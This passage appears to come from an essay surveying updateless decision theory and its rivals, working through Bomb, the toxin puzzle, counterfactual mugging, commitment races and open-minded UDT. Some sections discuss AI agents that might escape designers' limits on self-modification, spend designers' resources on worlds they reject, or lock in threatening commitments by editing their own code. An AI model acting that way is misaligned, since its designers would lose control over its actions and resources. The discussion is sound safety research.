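MacAskill prefers what he calls global CDT, which applies the causal standard to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates, for example because other people can tell who is cooperative and seek them out. These judgments are consistent because a rational disposition can lead to an irrational act.

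However, global CDT still evaluates dispositions using the agent's current beliefs. It therefore recommends acquiring some of the same dispositions as UDT, but it doesn't recommend honouring commitments the agent had no chance to make. For example, it doesn't recommend paying Omega if the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed heads.

MacAskill's main objection to FDT is a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn him to death if he takes that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated him and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted he would take the right one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. He is alone in the universe and nobody will ever predict his choices again.

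CDT and EDT recommend taking the right box and paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the left box with the bomb, and so does UDT if the predictor simulated him seeing a bomb. Judged in advance as a policy, taking the right box always costs $100, while taking the left box costs nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless he values his life at more than 100 ÷ 10⁻²⁴ = 10²⁶ dollars.

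MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who knows for certain the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. UDT violates this principle in Bomb and whenever it requires an agent to pay Omega after heads.

A commenter on the essay defends UDT by asking how the agent came to be in front of the bomb. The commenter argues that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to describe a procedure that puts agents into it, and should judge agents by how well they do across the whole procedure. In Bomb, the procedure includes the prediction, and almost every agent who would take the left box finds no bomb in it.

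### Can an earlier plan make a later act rational?

Some philosophers reject the view that a rational disposition can lead to irrational acts. They argue that it can be rational to carry out a plan's later steps because it was rational to adopt the plan.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) is a good test of this idea. A billionaire offers to pay someone $1,000,000 for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention, he gets the money before it is time to drink, and he may then change his mind. He may not use outside help to form the intention, such as hypnosis or a contract with a penalty.

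Suppose he would pay $1,000 to avoid the illness. By tomorrow afternoon, the billionaire will have already paid him or decided not to, so drinking can only make him ill. He can foresee this tonight, so he expects not to drink, and it is hard to see how he could intend to do something he is sure he won't do. Parfit similarly says that a stranded driver who knows he always does what is best for himself can't decide to keep his promise to pay his rescuer, because he knows he will break it.

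Philosophers call Strotz's consistent planning "sophisticated choice". An agent that plans around its later self in this way wins nothing in the toxin puzzle, although it would gladly accept a day's illness for $1,000,000.

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defends resolute choice as an alternative. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best overall and follows it because it has adopted it, even if it would otherwise prefer to act differently when the time comes. It intends to drink the toxin, drinks it, and ends up $999,000 better off.

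Resolute choice differs from installing a device that forces one to drink. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, describes a past decision as having rational authority over later conduct. Someone who acts on an earlier decision is still in rational control of what he does. A supporter of CDT will ask where this authority comes from, since the decision has already had any good effects it was going to have.

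David Gauthier gives an answer in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). Roughly, he thinks an agent should carry out a plan if it can still expect to do better by completing the plan than if it had never adopted it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because being ill with $1,000,000 is better than being well without it. Carrying out a failed threat usually doesn't pass. If Bob steals from Alice despite her threat, hunting him down leaves her worse off than if she had never threatened him.

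The table compares these views with UDT, using the simplest form of resolute choice. It assumes that the scanner detects an intention to drink only in people who will actually drink, and that Bob is easy to deter.

| Situation | Sophisticated choice | Resolute choice | Gauthier's test | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin puzzle | Doesn't drink | Drinks | Drinks | Drinks |
| Bob has stolen despite Alice's threat | Lets it go | Carries out the threat, if that was her plan | Lets it go | Carries out the threat |
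| Counterfactual mugging, announced before the flip | Refuses | Pays, if that was the plan | Refuses | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging, first heard of after heads | Refuses | Has no plan to keep | Refuses | Pays |

Under Gauthier's test, the agent refuses to pay Omega because, once the coin has landed heads, completing the plan leaves it $10 poorer than if it had never had one. A resolute agent can pay, but only if it made a plan in time. A UDT agent needs no earlier plan and doesn't abandon a policy because it was unlucky.

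The billionaire rewards the intention to drink, so UDT recommends drinking only if someone can't sincerely intend to drink without later doing it. If he could sincerely intend at midnight to drink and still refuse in the afternoon, that would be his best policy, and he would keep the whole $1,000,000.

### Does a useful theory have to be true?

Gauthier also made a more ambitious argument, which closely resembles the argument from tiling. He held that people should keep mutually beneficial agreements even when they could gain by breaking them, and should otherwise maximise their own utility, a theory he called constrained maximization. As Darwall (2022) explains, Gauthier argued that agents should accept this theory instead of simply maximising utility, and inferred that it is the correct theory of rational conduct.

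In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) disputes the last step. The self-interest theory may recommend believing Gauthier's theory, because believing it would make people trustworthy and others would then cooperate with them. But Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that this recommendation doesn't show Gauthier's theory is true. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two conflict. If the self-interest theory is false, its recommendations don't matter.

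The same objection applies to the claim that UDT must be right because CDT recommends adopting it. If CDT is right, UDT is wrong wherever the two disagree, and if CDT is wrong, its recommendation isn't evidence for UDT. Demski avoids this objection when he uses tiling as a filter, because he argues only that CDT is flawed if it recommends its own replacement, though Parfit would reply that this isn't a flaw.

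Gauthier might say that it is at least rational to accept his theory, and that even scientists can't show more than that about their own theories. Parfit answers that this confuses two kinds of reason for accepting a theory. Scientists have evidence that their theories are true, whereas Gauthier has shown only that believing his theory would be useful.

Parfit also gives counterexamples. In one, two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide his dispositions. One acquires a bomb and the habit of carrying out threats, planning to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless the other gives him a coconut. In an early version of his view, Gauthier accepted that it would be rational to keep the coconut and die, because it had been reasonable to acquire the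 disposition to ignore threats.

Gauthier later required the agent to have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had in fact made his life go better. Parfit therefore adds that ignoring threats once saved the man's life, and that rescuers have just landed, so he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. The disposition has done him more good than harm, so on Gauthier's revised view he should still die rather than hand it over. Gauthier could instead say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is in one's interests. But then it would be rational to break a promise whenever one could do so quickly and in secret, which Gauthier wanted to rule out.

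UDT is closest to Gauthier's early view. Suppose slavery is half as bad as death. If the man gives in to threats, he will certainly become a slave, and if he ignores them, he will die only if the other man threatens him by mistake. Under UDT, he keeps the coconut if his prior probability of such a mistake was below one half. Parfit would find this as hard to believe as Gauthier's conclusion.

Another of Parfit's examples is less of a problem for UDT. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This doesn't help deter the robber, who already knows what the drug does. On Gauthier's view the burning is still rational, because it comes from a useful disposition. Under UDT, an act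 isn't rational just because it comes with a useful disposition. If the robber could predict that the man would refuse to open the safe, refusing might be part of the best policy, but burning the manuscripts would not.

### What one would have bound oneself to do

Parfit's defence of the self-interest theory relies on the harm coming from a person's disposition, but following a theory's advice can also cause harm directly. Meacham discusses a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one over two minutes. The first piece is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. Eating each piece gives her utility equal to its size, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden, and expulsion has a utility of −10.

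Eve thinks that taking one piece has no bearing on whether she takes the others. Whatever else she does, one more piece makes her slightly better off, so both CDT and EDT tell her to take it. She reasons this way every time, eats the whole apple and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had stopped after 100 pieces, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden. She loses Eden because of what she does, not because a predictor rewards irrationality, so Parfit's explanation of Kate's case doesn't apply to hers.

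Arntzenius and his co-authors blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not the theory she follows. Meacham, who calls the assumption behind this defence the Binding Principle, objects that giving Eve a way to bind herself changes the problem. Even if she would do well in some other situation, that doesn't excuse the advice the theory gives her in this one.

Meacham also asks when a decision rule should be "self-recommending", meaning that no other way of choosing is better by the rule's own standard. He doesn't expect this in every case. An agent that knows a coin landed heads, but expects to forget this before betting on it, may reasonably prefer a rule that always bets on heads. An agent that expects its values to change may prefer a rule that serves its present values. An alcoholic who expects to give in if he goes to a bar should stay at home, even though going and not drinking would be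 better.

If we set these cases aside, EDT still fails to recommend itself in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and CDT fails to do so in the apple case. Meacham treats this as a mark against both theories but allows that one of them might still be the best overall.

His alternative, cohesive decision theory, tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do. It ranks "comprehensive strategies", which assign an act to every combination of credences, utilities and options the agent might have. A credence is a degree of belief, and a strategy's value is

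sum over w of ic(w : S) × iu(w)

where w is a possible course of the world, S is the strategy, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The colon can be read in two ways. In the evidential version, ic(w : S) is the probability of w given that the agent follows S. In the causal version, it is the probability that w would come about if the agent followed S.

Meacham published this in 2010, and it is very close to UDT 1.1. Both rules choose a whole plan by beliefs the agent held before its observations, and both let the plan respond to what the agent learns. Neither requires the agent to have made a commitment, and Meacham notes that this distinguishes his rule from those of Gauthier and McClennen. There are also some differences:

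| | UDT 1.1 | Cohesive decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| What a plan responds to | Observations | Credences, utilities and available acts |
| Beliefs used to rank plans | The agent's prior | Its first credences, or those it ought to have with no evidence |
| Utilities used to rank plans | One fixed utility function | Initial utilities, or current ones in a second version |
| How a plan bears on predictions | Through everything that depends on the agent's algorithm, in Dai's version | Through evidence or through causes, depending on the version |

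The last difference affects what the agent does. If a predictor studied someone's ancestry before he was born, nothing he did could have caused her prediction. The causal version of Meacham's rule would then have him take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, while the evidential version would have him take one.

People often ask Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences instead of its current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the question assumes that standard decision theory is correct. He thinks we should judge his rule by whether its recommendations are intuitively right. Bomb is a problem for this defence because the evidential version of his rule would tell the agent to take the box with the bomb, for the same reason that UDT does.

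### Putting an agent into a problem

In his essay *Coherent Care* (February 2026), Demski tries to move the debate beyond conflicting intuitions by distinguishing three ways to think about decision theory. The advice stance treats a theory as advice for someone who already faces a choice. The design stance treats it as a blueprint for an agent that must do well in many problems. The naturalist stance treats it as an attempt to understand the agents we find in the world, such as animals.

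Someone who gives advice starts from what Demski calls a decision-point, which is the agent's current beliefs, values and available acts. Someone who designs an agent chooses a decision procedure, a function that takes any decision-point and returns an act. Demski defines a decision problem as a possibly random function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world, meaning a record of everything that happened.

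Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows why this matters. Someone advising an agent that already sees $1,000,000 in the large box will tell it to take the $1,000 in the small box too. As a decision problem in Demski's sense, with a perfect predictor, it works like this:

1. The predictor asks the procedure what it would do on seeing the large box full.
2. If the answer is to leave the small box, she fills the large box. Otherwise, she leaves it empty.
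3. The agent sees the boxes and does what its procedure says.

If we put in CDT or EDT, the answer in step 1 is to take both boxes, so the agent finds the large box empty and gets $1,000. If we put in UDT, the agent finds the large box full and gets $1,000,000. Taking both boxes at that point, as the adviser recommends, would gain an extra $1,000, but an agent that follows such advice never finds the large box full.

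Demski rejects some writers' conclusion that UDT and its rivals answer different questions, one about policies and the other about acts. He argues that even assessing a single choice requires knowing whether the agent could be in the situation described. In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, so smokers get cancer more often even though smoking is harmless. CDT recommends that everyone smoke, so an agent that knows it follows CDT can't treat its own smoking as a sign of the lesion, and the statistics that define the problem don't apply to it.

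Demski thinks it is unfair to blame a theory for a bad result if the agent had false beliefs about its situation. He therefore wants problems to be "calibrated", a term he defines in two ways.

A problem is observation-calibrated if the agent's beliefs after each observation match how often things are true in that problem when the observation is made. This condition doesn't apply to observations that never occur. A CDT agent never sees a full box, so the predictor can ask about that case without violating the condition. Counterfactual mugging also meets the condition, since after heads the agent correctly believes that the coin landed heads. If we accept this definition and compare procedures by their average results, agents that pay Omega earn $45 and agents that refuse earn nothing, so UDT is best.

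Subjective-state calibration is stricter, because it requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate whenever its decision procedure runs, even when the predictor is only imagining the agent. An imagined CDT agent can't believe that the large box really is full, because it isn't. The agent can believe only that the box looks full and that the agent itself may be imaginary.

In counterfactual mugging, Omega consults the agent's decision procedure once if the coin lands heads, when it really asks for the money, and once if it lands tails, when it works out what the agent would have done. An agent that gets the request must therefore give heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. If it cares about the money its real self will receive, paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so even a CDT agent pays after updating on everything it knows.

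Demski prefers observation calibration, which seems more general to him. The stricter definition leaves out predictors who can truly deceive an imagined agent, and it needs a rule for assigning probabilities when an agent is consulted several times in the same run. But he admits that he might come to see the two definitions as equally expressive.

A supporter of CDT can reject both. Demski quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational and don't fully know themselves. Someone might follow CDT without knowing it, worry about the statistics on smoking, and want to know what to do. Demski replies that a designer has no reason to build in such ignorance. He concedes that real agents often have false beliefs, and he would eventually like to replace calibration with guarantees about what an agent will learn.

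### Judging choices or judging agents

Parfit, MacAskill and Demski can agree on what happens in all these cases, including that an agent disposed to take one box will probably end up richer, and that someone who already sees both boxes full gains $1,000 by taking both. They disagree about whether decision theory should assess the choice from the agent's current position or assess the agent across all the positions the problem might have put it in. If decision theory assesses single choices, a theory that recommends its own replacement may still be right about each one, but if it assesses whole agents, the recommendation shows that an agent following the theory is worse than one following its replacement.

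People who assess single choices can say that nobody should burn to death to save $100. But the correct theory may then be a poor guide to what kind of agent to be or build. MacAskill accepts this, and expects a messy answer to what we should program into an AI, one that depends on the world and the available computing power. Eve is a harder case for this view because she makes the recommended choice every time, and foresees that the choices together will make her lose Eden.

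Those who assess whole agents can explain what Eve does wrong, but they have to accept that an agent should sometimes choose what it knows will be worse for it. They also have to say which choices belong to the same agent. Demski suggests, from the naturalist stance, that an agent's decisions share a purpose, as an animal's organs do, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. One way to make this precise is to say that the decisions conflict under a procedure if some other procedure would be better for at least one decision-point and worse for none.

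Eve's choices fail this test, since stopping after 100 pieces would be better from every point at which she chooses. The test doesn't settle counterfactual mugging. The agent values a policy of paying at $45 before the flip but at −$10 after heads, so neither paying nor refusing is better from both points. Demski allows that an agent might care only about the real world and be unsure which world that is. He thinks such an agent could reasonably refuse to pay, though he hasn't worked out the details.

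Demski acknowledges another drawback of assessing whole agents. For any observation-calibrated problem, UDT picks out a best procedure, but no single procedure is best for all of them. Suppose an agent knows that the coin landed heads and that Omega wants $10, but its current beliefs don't include how likely heads was beforehand. If the coin was fair, paying was the better policy, with an expected value of $45. If the coin had a 99% chance of landing heads, paying was worth 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 10 = −$8.90, so refusing was better. The decision-point is the same in both problems, so a procedure whose only input is the decision-point must get one of them wrong.

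UDT needs a prior as well as the decision-point to choose between paying and refusing. CDT and EDT need only the decision-point, though for CDT it must include information about causes. Demski calls the need for a prior "a real cost of UDT". He thinks this drawback is small if the agent comes with a prior, as in many theoretical models, but large if the agent's concepts change as it learns, because its earliest beliefs may then not cover the choices it later faces.

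## From which state of knowledge should the commitments be chosen?

Which commitments an agent would have wanted to make depends on what it knew at the time. Suppose Omega flips the coin for counterfactual mugging on Monday without showing the agent the result. On Tuesday, the agent catches a glimpse that makes it 95% sure the coin landed heads. On Wednesday, Omega shows the agent that the coin landed heads and asks for the $10.

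| Beliefs used to judge the policy | Probability of heads | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's | 0.5 | $45 |
| Tuesday's | 0.95 | −$4.50 |
| Wednesday's | 1 | −$10 |

An EDT agent's successor would pay if the rewrite happened on Monday but refuse if it happened on Tuesday. A UDT agent pays even if it first runs on Wednesday, as long as its prior gives heads a probability of 0.5.

An updateful agent's willingness to rewrite itself therefore doesn't explain why an agent should honour the commitments it would have made before it had learned anything. UDT requires agents to do this, and that requirement needs a separate defence.

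### Building an agent after the coin has landed

Wyeth argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that consistency can be in tension with learning, and has also raised an objection from the point of view of people who build agents. Suppose engineers know that the coin landed heads and are about to switch on an agent that will meet Omega. If they build a UDT agent with a prior of 0.5, it will hand over their $10, and they know they will get nothing for it, so they would do better to build an agent that refuses.

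The conflict can arise even when the engineers aren't certain. At these stakes, paying is worthwhile when the probability of heads is below 10/11. The agent uses its prior probability and the engineers use their current one, so they disagree whenever one is below 10/11 and the other is above it.

Wyeth calls such payments a tax to universes that the designers know are not their own. In what he describes as the standard picture, a UDT agent has something like the Solomonoff prior, which covers every universe a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Such an agent could pay tax to all of these universes, though Wyeth allows that in practice it may have no opportunity. Because it keeps judging by its original prior, its differences with its designers may never fade.

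Wyeth thinks this is bad for the agent's capabilities as well as its safety. An agent that tries to do well across all possible universes will probably lose out to rivals that first learn about this one. If it had a lucky prior and became powerful anyway, it would use its designers' resources on worlds they don't believe in. He therefore wants agents to keep updating at least until they are smarter and more knowledgeable than people.

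A supporter of UDT can reply that the engineers are themselves in a counterfactual mugging. If Omega can predict what they would build after seeing heads, it can reward them on tails for being willing to build an agent that pays. Before the flip, they would have valued that willingness at $45. Wyeth answers that people who never bound themselves behind a veil of ignorance should be glad they didn't, and shouldn't pay now. This won't persuade someone who thinks people should be updateless too, but even that person has reason to worry about the agent's prior, because an agent that starts from beliefs different from their own will honour different commitments. Wyeth doubts there is a single objective prior that both could adopt.

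Dai, who proposed UDT, wrote in 2023 that he was not sure it was on the right track. He thought its main lesson might be that decision theory is more puzzling than people had realised.

One of Wyeth's two suggestions for keeping an agent updating is to withhold the ability to self-modify until the agent is roughly as intelligent as its designers. This agent doesn't tile, since it would stop updating if it could, but Wyeth does not find that terrible. He argues that an agent in the real world can never fully control what its later selves do, so theorists shouldn't study only agents that tile. However, Demski's worry about safeguards applies here, because the designers would be relying on a restriction that the agent has a motive to escape.

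The alternative is an agent that doesn't initially want to rewrite itself. It could be a UDT agent whose prior makes it cautious about self-modification, or a corrigible agent that trusts only its designers to change its code. Wyeth adds that this may be easier in practice than in theory, because an agent may find it hard to identify rewrites that look like improvements.

### Paying repeatedly for one flip

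Wyeth also asks what an agent should do if Omega keeps asking for another $10 on the same coin flip. The answer depends on how much the agent's willingness to pay would have earned it if the coin had landed tails.

Suppose Omega gives $100 on tails only if the agent would have met all n demands on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying every time is worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10n = 50 − 5n

dollars. This is positive when n is below 10, and at n = 10 the agent is indifferent. An agent that knows there will be 12 demands refuses them all.

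If Omega doesn't announce the number of demands, a UDT agent can end up paying more than $100. Suppose there will be either 4 demands or 12, with equal probability. Stopping after the fourth is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 = $5. Paying to the end is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = $10, since the average total payment is $80. If Omega makes a fifth demand, the agent learns there will be 12. The remaining eight cost $80 and secure a $100 reward on tails, so it pays all 12, for a total of $120. Had it known from the start that there would be 12, it would have refused to pay at all.

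Now suppose each demand comes with its own $100 reward on tails. Each payment is worth $45 before the flip, and nothing the agent learns between demands changes this, so the agent never stops paying. After 100 demands it is $1,000 poorer, even though its policy was worth $4,500 under its prior.

*In defense of open-minded UDT* describes a version in which Omega asks for $100 every week forever, and would have paid $10,000 a week had the coin landed the other way. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more uneasy still if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Several commenters were happy to keep paying. One compared the case to Omega visiting once and asking for a recurring payment, which is how UDT treats it. Demski later accepted that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition.

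He considers another example more convincing. Imagine a Lizard World whose inhabitants value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They reward an agent that arrives there if its policy would be to refuse Omega on Earth. Let the agent's prior give Lizard World a probability of z, and let the reward be R dollars. If the agent would otherwise play one game with Omega on Earth, refusing is the better policy when

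z × R > (1 − z) × 45

If z is 50%, any reward above $45 is enough, but if z is 1%, the reward must be above $4,455. A UDT agent that is certain it is on Earth may therefore refuse to pay Omega because of lizards it knows it will never meet. When theorists say that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging, they assume the prior contains no scenario like this one.

A commenter objected that other theories have the same problem. For example, an updateful agent might never eat an apple because it expects a god to reward it after death. Demski thinks the problem is significantly worse for UDT. An updateful agent drops Lizard World from its calculations when it learns that it is on Earth, but a UDT agent does not.

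Another commenter suggested that worlds rewarding refusal might be balanced by worlds punishing it. Demski doubted that everything would cancel out but softened his claim. He now says such possibilities will probably often influence a UDT agent with a broad prior more than what it knows about its own world, unless the agent is designed to avoid the problem.

### The advantage of committing early

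Agents could avoid some of these results by learning more before they fix their policies, but Soto points out that waiting puts them at a strategic disadvantage. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin show why with a version of the game of Chicken, published on LessWrong in July 2023.

Alice and another driver are heading towards each other, and each can swerve or dare to drive on. The other driver predicts Alice's policy and moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. He swerves if he predicts that she would dare even after seeing him dare, and otherwise he dares. But there is a probability p that he is crazy and will dare whatever he predicts. Always daring is then worth −10p to her, and swerving when he dares is worth −1, so daring is better if p is below 10%.

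Suppose p is 5%, and Alice will receive a report on whether the driver is crazy. If she ignores it and always dares, her expected payoff is −0.5. If she swerves only after a report that he is crazy, and nobody can fake the report, she gets −0.05 on average. But if an ordinary driver can pass himself off as crazy, he will do so whenever he foresees that she would swerve, and she gets −1.

One reader replied to Soto that an updateless agent should do at least as well as an updateful one, because it can follow an updateful policy whenever that looks best. Soto agrees that updatelessness is exactly right for someone who only wants to maximise expected value under a given prior. But that prior may be wrong about Alice's road, and he expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments. He also sees no convincing reason to think that most superintelligent systems would arrive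 at beliefs that let them cooperate.

If both drivers can commit, they may race to do so first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that judge acts only by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, so each agent wants to be the first to commit to something the other has to accept. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. If both throw theirs out without knowing what the other has done, they crash.

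How much each agent has learned about the other when it commits matters, not the clock time. Two agents would both benefit from thinking longer, but each has a reason to commit before it understands the other. *The Commitment Races problem* compares becoming updateless to making many commitments all at once. An agent that can't foresee every logical consequence of its beliefs therefore still has to decide how long to think before it fixes its policy.

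Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that resolve early on to punish bullies, but define bullying differently. Suppose they later have to divide $100, and A has a use for only $50. A follows the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains and here gives each system $50. B follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, under which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have got. This gives A about $33 of a possible $50 and B about $67 of a possible $100. B therefore regards A as a bully for asking for $50, and A regards B as a bully for asking for $67. Each may understand the other perfectly by then, but both are still committed to fighting.

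One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could make devastating commitments more easily, by altering its code, and more credibly. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but he is less confident than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad that he could not bind himself to it.

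Updatelessness only partly solves the problem of commitment races, though some readers see it as the cure. In a game of Chicken, an updateful agent can be harmed by learning that its opponent has thrown out the steering wheel, because it will then swerve. An updateless agent can learn this safely if its policy is to dare anyway. But updatelessness doesn't help two agents whose priors led them to incompatible policies, as with the systems dividing the $100.

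### Using recent beliefs

Wyeth advises people who want to follow UDT to start from a reasonably recent set of beliefs, such as everything they know when they adopt UDT. They would honour every commitment they would have wanted to make from then on, but none from before. He doubts this matters much in practice. He thinks the real world contains hardly any problems like Newcomb's, so EDT is an excellent approximation. He also thinks people can't bind themselves reliably.

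After the switch, such an agent tiles under the same conditions as any other UDT agent, because the tiling theorems don't require a particular prior. Before the switch, it still updates, so it has a motive to rewrite itself. In the first example, an agent that plans to switch on Tuesday will refuse Omega on Wednesday, so on Monday it would pay up to $45 to switch a day earlier.

Vanessa Kosoy suggested another approach, in which precommitments expire after a finite time. Demski's essay discusses a similar condition called Eventual Learning. On day t, the agent follows UDT using the beliefs it would have had after updating on everything up to day f(t). The function f never decreases and grows without limit, so the agent eventually takes every fact into account, though perhaps long after learning it.

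Suppose an agent waits ten weeks before it updates on a fact. If Omega flips a new coin before each weekly demand, the agent always pays, because it has not yet updated on the latest flip. If Omega keeps using the first flip, the agent pays ten times and then stops. The lizards also stop affecting its choices ten weeks after it learns that it is on Earth.

However, this agent doesn't tile. Suppose it expects 100 weekly demands based on one coin flip, each with its own $100 reward if the coin lands tails. Before the flip, it values paying all 100 at $4,500, but it foresees that it will pay only ten, which is worth $450. It would therefore pay up to $4,050 for a device that made it continue. So would an agent whose commitment expires after ten weeks.

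Demski hoped for a version without an arbitrary cutoff, and Kosoy replied that the agent might choose any finite cutoff for itself. If there are 100 demands, it would choose 100 weeks. If the demands never end and it values later money as much as earlier money, it has no best choice, because a longer cutoff is always better. If it discounts each week by 1%, paying forever is worth $4,500, and stopping after 460 weeks is worth about $44 less. It would still prefer to rewrite itself, but a long enough cutoff makes the gain from doing so as small as we like.

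Demski also considers keeping UDT unchanged and looking for a prior under which it learns anyway. Such a prior would have to limit how much an agent's payoff in one possible world depends on what it would do in others. The agent could then tile as an ordinary UDT agent does. But the prior would have to rule out Lizard World and endless demands on one flip, and Demski concedes that such situations may be possible in reality. He leaves open whether a prior could rule these out and still be broad enough for the agent to learn about cases like counterfactual mugging.

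One commenter on the essay would have an agent keep to its prior about physical facts, such as how a coin lands, but learn about logical facts, such as the digits of pi. The agent would then keep paying when the problem depends on a coin flip, but eventually stop paying when it depends on a digit of pi.

### Deferring to a prior one does not yet know

An agent may also have a bad prior because it has failed to think of something. Macé, Clifton and Kollin call an agent "closed-minded" if it keeps to its plan after thinking of a new possibility. An "open-minded" agent revises its prior to the one it now thinks it should have had at the start. Among the policies consistent with what it has already done, it then follows the one that is best by the revised prior.

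Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy drivers, so she plans to dare. When the other driver dares, she realises that he might be crazy. If she had thought of this beforehand, she would have given it a probability of 20%. Daring would then have been worth −2 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

With ordinary updating, an Alice who planned to dare and saw him dare would be practically certain that he was crazy, because a normal driver would have swerved if he had predicted that she would dare. The open-minded Alice instead uses only the 20% she thinks she should have started with. If she had settled on 5%, daring would have been worth −0.5, and she would dare even now.

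A normal driver can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. He foresees that if he dares, she will think of crazy drivers and swerve, so he dares. She gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got had she been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always follow the policy that is best under its revised prior and also avoid this kind of exploitation. They consider a rule under which the agent refuses to reconsider whenever reconsidering would let it be exploited. But under that rule Alice crashes into drivers who really are crazy, so Macé and colleagues prefer to accept some exploitation.

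They don't prove that open-minded agents tile. They think such an agent would want to become closed-minded only if at least one of three things were true:

- Reconsidering its policy takes too much computation.
- It expects to acquire beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse.
- Others treat closed-minded agents differently, perhaps because they are easier to simulate.

A tiling theorem would have to exclude all three. Fairness assumptions might exclude the first and third, but excluding the second requires a model of what the agent now believes about its later beliefs, and their framework has no such model.

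Demski applies open-mindedness to the question of which prior is correct. In his essay, an imaginary opponent proposes giving an AI system exactly our own prior. The opponent argues that a system with a broader prior would make sacrifices for worlds we don't believe in, while one whose prior contained too much knowledge would miss trades we would endorse. Demski answers that we don't know what our own prior is. Suppose researchers have narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe by the standards of the other. If the system can find out which is correct, they will want it to update on the answer and then follow UDT with the correct prior.

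In *Seeking Collaborators*, he describes this as aligning an agent with an unknown prior, and hopes to build new tiling results on it. A commenter on the earlier essay agreed that we don't yet know what our priors should be, but thought this was more a problem for philosophy than for learning.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

An updateless agent may refuse to learn which prior or which values are correct. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) illustrates this with an AI system whose designers don't know whether people value puppies or rainbows and give each possibility a probability of 0.5. The system will find out within seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with the right thing is worth 90 if people value puppies and 100 if they value rainbows, because puppies are harder to make.

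The result depends on whether each set of values also covers what the system would have done in the other possible world. Demski calls values that do "nosy neighbours". For example, they might count puppies that appear only in a detailed simulation of the other world. The table assumes that nosy values give both worlds equal weight.

| Policy | Value if the values cover only the actual world | Value if they cover both worlds |
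|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make whichever people don't value | 0 | 95 |

If the values cover only the actual world, a system using UDT makes what people want, just as it would under an updateful theory. If the values are nosy, the system makes rainbows even after it learns that people value puppies.

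Geometric UDT instead treats the choice of policy as a bargain between the hypotheses. If they can't agree, the agent falls back on an updateful policy b. Otherwise, it picks the policy with the largest product of gains over b:

argmax over π of product over h of [Eₚ(u | π∗ = π, h) − Eₚ(u | b, h)]

Here h stands for each hypothesis in turn. A commenter pointed out that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the rule should consider only policies that do at least as well as b under every hypothesis.

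With nosy values, the fallback of making whatever people value scores 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Always making rainbows would score 200 and 0, and the loss under the puppy hypothesis rules it out. Any change here that raises one score lowers the other, so the system keeps the fallback and makes puppies if people value them.

An example from the 2024 essay shows how a bargain can lead an agent to pay Omega only some of the time. The agent has $500, and Omega will demand $100 five times, all based on one coin flip. For each demand, Omega would have paid $10,000 if the coin had landed the other way. The fallback here leaves each side with nothing.

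| Demands met | Wealth if the coin favours the agent | Wealth if it doesn't | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

UDT maximises the average, so it meets all five demands. The bargain maximises the product, so it meets two.

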